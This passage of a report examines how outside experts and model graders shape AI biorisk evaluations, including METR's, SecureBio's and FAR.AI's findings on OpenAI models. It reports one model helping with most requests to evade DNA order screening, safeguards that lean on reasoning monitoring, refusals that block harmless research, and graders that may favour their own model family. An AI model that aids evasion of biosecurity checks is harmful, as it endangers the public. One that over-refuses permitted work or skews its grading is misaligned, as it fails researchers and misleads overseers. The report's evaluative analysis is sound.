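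METR's recommendations went to both the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, which assessed the risk and concluded that the retrained model was below High. METR could read the published paper afterwards, but it could not check the last step of the argument without the thresholds.

METR also published its disagreement. OpenAI had to approve the text first, and asked METR to remove a reference to how an earlier draft of the paper differed from the final version, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR said the edit did not change its conclusions. But the reference was part of METR's discussion of the missing criteria, so readers lost some evidence about the point the two sides disagreed on most.

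In its own tests, SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest available open-weight model, but worse than o3. That result alone might suggest that the release would give attackers something new. Soon after the assessment, however, two more open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI ran its own comparison of these models with gpt-oss and concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI was right to update the comparison, but it would have been more convincing if SecureBio had run it.

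### Similar evidence, different decisions

OpenAI made these three decisions within about a month, using many of the same biology tests.

| Model | Biology results | Classification | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | About o3's level, better at combining sources | High | Precaution after several small improvements |
| gpt-oss-120b, retrained | Generally below o3 | Not High | Below indicative thresholds on protocol tests |
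| GPT-5 | About o3's level | High | Preparation for later versions |

OpenAI had some good reasons to be less cautious with gpt-oss than with the other two models, even though precaution would seem most warranted for the only one it could not restrict after release. It had tried hard to make gpt-oss more dangerous, and the model still performed below o3. Attackers could also already download models of similar ability, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit them.

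But a High classification would also have had more serious consequences for OpenAI with gpt-oss than with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI could meet the safeguard requirement for ChatGPT agent by monitoring conversations and banning users. It could not do this for a model running on other people's computers, so it might have had to withhold gpt-oss altogether. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

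### When experts and benchmarks disagree

Expert findings and benchmark results sometimes differ because they measure different things. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent failed them too. SecureBio then gave it ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an improvement that the virology questions had not shown.

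SecureBio chose questions that o3 typically failed, which weakens the comparison, because another model of equal ability could do better on them just by having different strengths. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the agent gained nothing on the virology questions that SecureBio had chosen in a similar way, but ten questions are too few to be sure. After a result like this, the evaluator should write a larger test of literature search, with questions chosen without regard to which model fails them.

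A disagreement can also come from a fault in the test. While SecureBio was testing the agent on two other benchmarks, the product apparently changed, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches. Its scores fell below o3's. These scores were no basis for ruling anything out, even though they appeared to contradict the experts who thought the agent was stronger. The right response would be to repeat the tests on a working version.

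If the disagreement remains after such checks, it seems reasonable to give more weight to a specific warning than to a general reassurance. If an expert says the model explained a particular step well enough for a novice to follow, the developer should add safeguards or delay the release until another specialist has checked the claim. If an expert doubts that novices could use the model, but a benchmark result crossed a preset threshold, the expert should have to identify the remaining obstacle and explain why the benchmark missed it before the doubt can override the result.

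This approach will sometimes restrict a safe model, and researchers who need help with legitimate work will be among those affected. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about which biological information is too dangerous to provide. It decided to lean towards refusing, and expects this to block some harmless requests. In one exercise, 16 people with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent and sent OpenAI 179 reports, 25 of which were about the model refusing too much.

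### What happens to dissent

A developer may disagree with an expert and still be right, but readers can judge this only if they know that the two disagreed. Sixteen of the 179 reports exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed the problem or decided, after a manual review, that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many reports had each outcome, so readers can't tell whether the exercise led to substantial improvements or whether OpenAI mostly overruled its own scoring, perhaps with good reason.

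OpenAI publishes some criticism. The ChatGPT agent system card includes a warning from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested the safeguards for 40 hours. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses and cautioned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. The same passage includes FAR.AI's conclusion that the agent appeared more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

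In the system card, OpenAI summarises its critics and chooses what to include. Readers can learn more when the experts also publish their own account. SecureBio did so for a 2026 model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and put a full technical report with its methods and scores on its website. It tested several versions of the model and reported results for the one it was told represented the launch candidate. Outside experts usually have to rely on the developer to tell them which version that is. If the developer then changes the model, their conclusions may not apply to the released version.

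The EU Code gives outside evaluators some protection. Samwald and colleagues explain that developers must include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, the safety document which developers send to the EU's AI Office. The evaluators keep control over publication. Developers can include criticism without endorsing it, although confidentiality obligations still apply.

A small panel can handle dissent more simply. Each expert could read a draft of the conclusion and record whether it represents their findings fairly. Anyone who objects could write a short statement. The developer would give it to the decision-makers and publish it after removing dangerous details. Experts should not have to agree with the decision, since it may depend on matters outside their field, such as how well the developer can detect misuse.

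### Missing evaluations under the EU Code

A developer whose search for outside evaluators fails must, as the EU Code requires, allow for the added uncertainty in its risk decision.

The Code requires a safety margin between the model's measured risk and the level the developer considers unacceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that the tests did not bring out the model's full ability. The natural way to account for a missing outside evaluation is therefore to increase the margin. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a test and normally requires a margin of five percentage points. A model that scores 43% would pass. Without an outside evaluation, the developer might increase the margin to ten points, and the same model would fail.

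If the developer decides that the risk is unacceptable, the Code does not let it proceed as planned. It must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market, and then assess the risk again.

The rule's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much uncertainty a missing evaluation adds. A developer could increase the margin by half a point and claim to have complied. But it would have to justify the margin in the Model Report, where it must also explain why it had no external evaluator. The AI Office could then ask why having no outside biologist had changed the margin so little.

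### A record of what experts changed

The Model Report must also describe whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. A developer could satisfy this with a sentence saying it had considered their views, but a reader needs a separate entry for each finding to trace an expert's influence. The table shows what an entry should contain, using METR's recommendation on ProtocolQA as an example.

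| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The claim, the evidence, who made it and how urgent it is | METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts |
| Response | Adopted, partly adopted or declined, and what changed | OpenAI fixed the test and ran all the models again |
| Reason | Why the developer responded in this way | An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance |
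| Owner | The person responsible, and a deadline | METR's account names no individual |
| Retest | Who checked the change, and the result | METR read the published paper and counted the recommendation as implemented |

In this example, the last step was only a document check. In a stronger retest, someone outside the original team would run the revised test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests focusing such retests on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and ProtocolQA met at least the last two conditions.

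Each entry also needs a number, because people may count the same advice differently. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI also counted 12 urgent recommendations, although there should have been at most 11, because METR marked six of its 17 as highly urgent and the other reviewers made only five in total. The two organisations may have split or labelled some items differently. The discrepancy is harmless in itself, but readers can't tell from the totals what happened to a particular urgent recommendation.

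The owner should not be the person whose product the finding would delay. One way to comply with the Code is to give responsibility for monitoring risk to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. That manager would be a good choice to approve the reasons for declining a recommendation.

The Code already requires developers to record their key decisions and show these records to the AI Office on request, but the records don't have to be in one place. An expert's warning might be in a survey, the response in the minutes of a meeting and the new test result in a spreadsheet. Someone compiling these documents a year later could easily miss a warning that nobody answered, whereas a single record would have an empty response field.

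A developer should keep the record open to revision after releasing a model. Its Model Report must describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification for the release would no longer hold, and it must update the report if it has reason to believe that the justification has been seriously weakened. For example, suppose a developer released a model because the model could not troubleshoot experiments. If a biologist later finds a way to make the model do so, the developer should reopen the original entry and test the model again.

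## How reliable is expert judgment, and can models replace it?

Evaluators can rarely find out whether an expert's warning about an attack was right, because nobody can ethically run the attack as an experiment. But they can check some of experts' predictions about models. Models matched specialists on a test sooner than experts predicted, but helped beginners in a laboratory less than experts predicted.

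### Predicting when models would match virologists

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 78% had a doctorate.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how this would change under various scenarios. The median rose to 1.5% if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, it fell back to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round safeguards) and the law required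 DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most of the experts thought models would not match the best team on a test in their own field until after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The risk estimates are harder to check, but they aren't very consistent with each other. Giving half of non-experts the ability to make a virus is a much more direct danger than a high test score, yet the median expert thought it slightly less risky. The difference between the two estimates may only be noise.

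The experts' 1.5% also seems higher than what people believed once the scenario came true. After o3 matched the virologists, the Institute surveyed a different panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%, though some panel members may not have known about o3's result. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a forecast about a hypothetical capability as a measurement of the risk once a model has it.

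### Predicting the laboratory trial

The second panel also predicted the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median predictions with the share of novices who completed the three core tasks. It also includes the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

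| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, made the worst predictions. The biosecurity experts did better than the virologists but worse than the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that this was only one trial. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant, although the ranking stayed the same in more than 75% of their resampling checks.

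The virologists' biggest mistake was expecting 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate. Their median forecasts with and without models imply that models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues pooled the data on the core tasks and estimated that models made success 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. By this rough measure, the virologists judged the models' effect at least as well as the superforecasters did.

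After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was reasonable because the trial tested only some of the skills an attacker would need.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Models help novices much more with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts.

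In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models made success on a typical task only about 1.4 times as likely. An evaluator who saw only the written results might have expected the novices to do about as well in a laboratory as a virologist. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't precisely measure how much benefit disappears in the laboratory. But it is a strong reason not to use a written score as an estimate of practical help.

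The trial did find signs that models helped, which its headline result did not show. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the others. This difference was statistically significant, though leaving out people who gave up can distort a comparison.

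So few people finished all the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that models made no difference, even for the 2025 models it tested.

It is even weaker evidence about 2026 models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that these no longer make several of the same mistakes. People may also have become better at using models. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong.

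Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst case. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial can't show whether models would help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It also didn't test how much models help trained scientists. A repeat with 2026 models would answer part of this, but none appears to have been published. Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of the model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The earlier panel's mistake about o3 suggests that these figures may be too low.

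### Where the errors come from

Experts may misjudge what novices find difficult because they learned the work long ago or mostly see novices who have help. A student in a virology laboratory usually has a supervisor and a written protocol. The trial's participants had neither, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

These mistakes can go in either direction. Hong and colleagues report that the protocols were much harder for novices than experts had predicted and pilot tests had suggested, particularly joining DNA and producing the virus. But growing cells, which many had thought would require years of tacit knowledge, was easier than expected. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to stop attackers, since the simplest route to misuse requires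 only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result supports this argument, but the low rate at which novices completed the protocols does not. An evaluator who asks experts about "laboratory skill" in general will miss these differences in difficulty between steps.

Specialists may also overrate threats in their own field. People who worry about pandemics are more likely to go into biosecurity, where they spend their days thinking about how a pandemic could start. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which biorisk experts gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability that a pathogen would kill over 1% of the world's population within five years. Only seven of these experts completed the final survey, and nobody knows which group was right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, superforecasters and experts gave similar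 estimates of how much the risk would rise as models became more capable. The evidence for this bias is mixed, so a developer shouldn't automatically discount a specialist's warning.

Small panels add random error. Suppose experts rate a model's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and their individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points. The average ratings of two panels of seven, drawn from the same pool, would differ by more than one point about a third of the time. If a developer used a new panel for each model, it could easily report an improvement that came only from the change of experts.

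Finally, experts' knowledge of models goes out of date. A virologist who last used a model a year ago may remember mistakes that newer ones no longer make. The experts who expected models to take until after 2030 may have known virology well but had little reason to follow AI closely. Letting experts use the current model before they give an opinion should reduce this error, but it won't help them predict what beginners can do.

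### Models as graders

OpenAI used a model to grade long-form biology answers and checked it against one biosecurity expert, but a comparison with one expert is limited evidence of a grader's reliability. Comparisons from related tasks give some idea of how far such a grader can be trusted.

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a randomised study in a bioinformatics course, where models graded about as well as human teaching assistants, though the models needed well-designed rubrics and examples that the assistants had already graded. Open-source models did as well as commercial ones, which would suit an evaluator who can't send sensitive answers to an outside company. But a teaching assistant knows what a good homework answer looks like, while the grader in a dangerous capability evaluation may have to judge a method that no one has tried.

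Research reports are a closer match, because they are long and can be partly right. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compares three models' grades with people's, using an agreement score in which 1 is perfect. When graders could only mark each criterion as met or not met, the models scored between 0.72 and 0.76, at least 12 to 17 percentage points below the best agreement between people. When graders could also give partial credit, the models' agreement dropped by about 20 points. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since more options create more ways to disagree. Still, an evaluator who uses a model as a grader would do well to break "mostly correct" into several yes-or-no criteria.

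Results from one subject may not carry over to another. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models' grades ranged from close to people's grades to far from them, depending on the rubric, the instructions and the subject. In one set of essay-scoring results, models' grades changed over time and between repeated runs. In cybersecurity, outside specialists lowered almost a third of Mythos Preview's severity ratings for real flaws.

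Models used as graders may also favour answers from their own family. The figures in *ResearchRubrics* show no consistent sign of this. GPT-5 agreed with human graders slightly less on reports from OpenAI's research agent than on those from Google's (0.719 against 0.732), while Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them most on reports from Google's agent (0.760). However, agreement scores don't show whether a grader's mistakes were generous or harsh, so they can't rule out favouritism.

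To measure an automated grader's bias toward its own model family, an evaluator needs people to grade the same answers. Suppose people pass 60% of the answers from each of two models, while the grader passes 70% of the answers from the model in its own family and 62% of those from the other. The grader has favored its own family by eight percentage points.

The harm from such a bias depends on the test. If a company uses one of its models to grade its newest model on a dangerous skill, favouritism will make the new model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. If the grader judges whether the new model refused properly, favouritism could hide a failure.

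### Models as question writers, probers and simulated experts

A model can quickly produce hundreds of questions, reword them, or turn a chemical database into a quiz. It is less suited to writing questions about tacit knowledge, because little of that knowledge is in its training text. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that scientists often face failed experiments and ambiguous images, while existing benchmarks use images selected for papers. OpenAI therefore built 100 tasks around raw experimental data. A model that wrote questions from the published literature would probably also leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images.

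Automated tests can do some of the probing. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. The most important finding came from a benchmark that tests whether a model will help someone evade DNA order screening. With OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. No group of virologists could have tried so many requests and compared the results with those of earlier models in four days.

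SecureBio also had virologists question the model by hand, which can reveal problems that no benchmark covers. An automated prober would be most useful for trying variations on a weakness a specialist has already found.

Some researchers want models to replace the experts who estimate risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes human domain experts as the most valid source of such estimates, but a scarce one. Participants thought superforecasters might partly replace them, and were divided over simulated experts, models that play the part of a specialist. Some recent work has found that simulated experts' estimates correlate strongly with those of people. The report recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi, as with human experts.

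Simulated experts, like human ones, need to be tested against outcomes, because agreement with human experts is a poor standard when the humans are wrong. A simulated virologist that predicted a 40% success rate for novices using models would have matched the real virologists exactly, but its prediction would have been nearly eight times too high. The report also acknowledges that groups of experts disagree with each other, so it isn't clear which group a simulation should match.

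### Checking a model that outscores the experts

A virologist who would answer a question wrongly can't reliably grade a model's answer to it. This is already a practical problem, because the newest models score nearly three times the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. The problem is worse for open-ended answers, because a fluent explanation can persuade an unsure grader. Joe Torres, who co-authored the novice trial, told Hindustan Times that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

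Teams of experts can do better than individuals. According to Hindustan Times, teams of top virologists are about level with models that score between 55% and 61% on the test, far above individual experts' scores. A developer could therefore have a team settle the most important disputed answers, though few could afford this for a whole test.

Evaluators can also use tasks whose results don't depend on an expert's opinion. In the novice trial, a machine counted the living cells, and sequencing showed whether participants had built the right DNA. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2's predictions against unpublished experimental results. In a SecureBio test, a model must rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance. Evaluators can recognise that a rebuilt tool outperforms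 the original even if none of them could have built it.

This works only where someone can run the experiment or the software. Experts still have to decide whether the result matters for an attack.

Errors in an answer key also matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 official answers are wrong, and a model loses a point whenever it answers one of those 10 questions correctly. A model that is right 60% of the time will lose 46 points, about six of them for correct answers. A model that is right 95% of the time will lose between 14 and 15 points, about two-thirds of them for correct answers. A specialist should therefore recheck the key when a strong model disagrees with it.

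However, if specialists check only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree, every correction will raise the model's score. They also need to check some questions on which the two agree, since both answers may come from the same mistake in a textbook.

### Cost and speed

SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. It ran the Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times on each of four versions of the model, producing more than 12,000 answers. A program can grade these because each answer is a selection from a list. If they had been written explanations, a virologist spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 1,000 hours to grade them. An automated grader could have finished before the release and would have applied the same rubric throughout.

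The argument for using experts is that automated graders can make mistakes that faster grading won't fix. A flawed grader can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and a second model with similar training may make it too. Checking a small random sample may not reveal the problem. If 5% of the answers are dangerous, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and a grader that misses one dangerous answer in five would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. Experts should therefore check a random sample plus extra answers that are likely to be dangerous, including some that the grader marked as harmless.

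Trials with people are slower than writing a good test, but not always more expensive. A co-author of the novice trial, writing for METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can reuse a benchmark on each new model, though it is less useful once models beat the experts. Staff and time are larger obstacles to trials than cost. The novice trial needed four people for more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running.

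METR therefore proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using their results to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. This is sensible for a model that a company can restrict later, but not for an open-weight model, because a trial might reveal a danger six months after release, when the developer can no longer restrict access.
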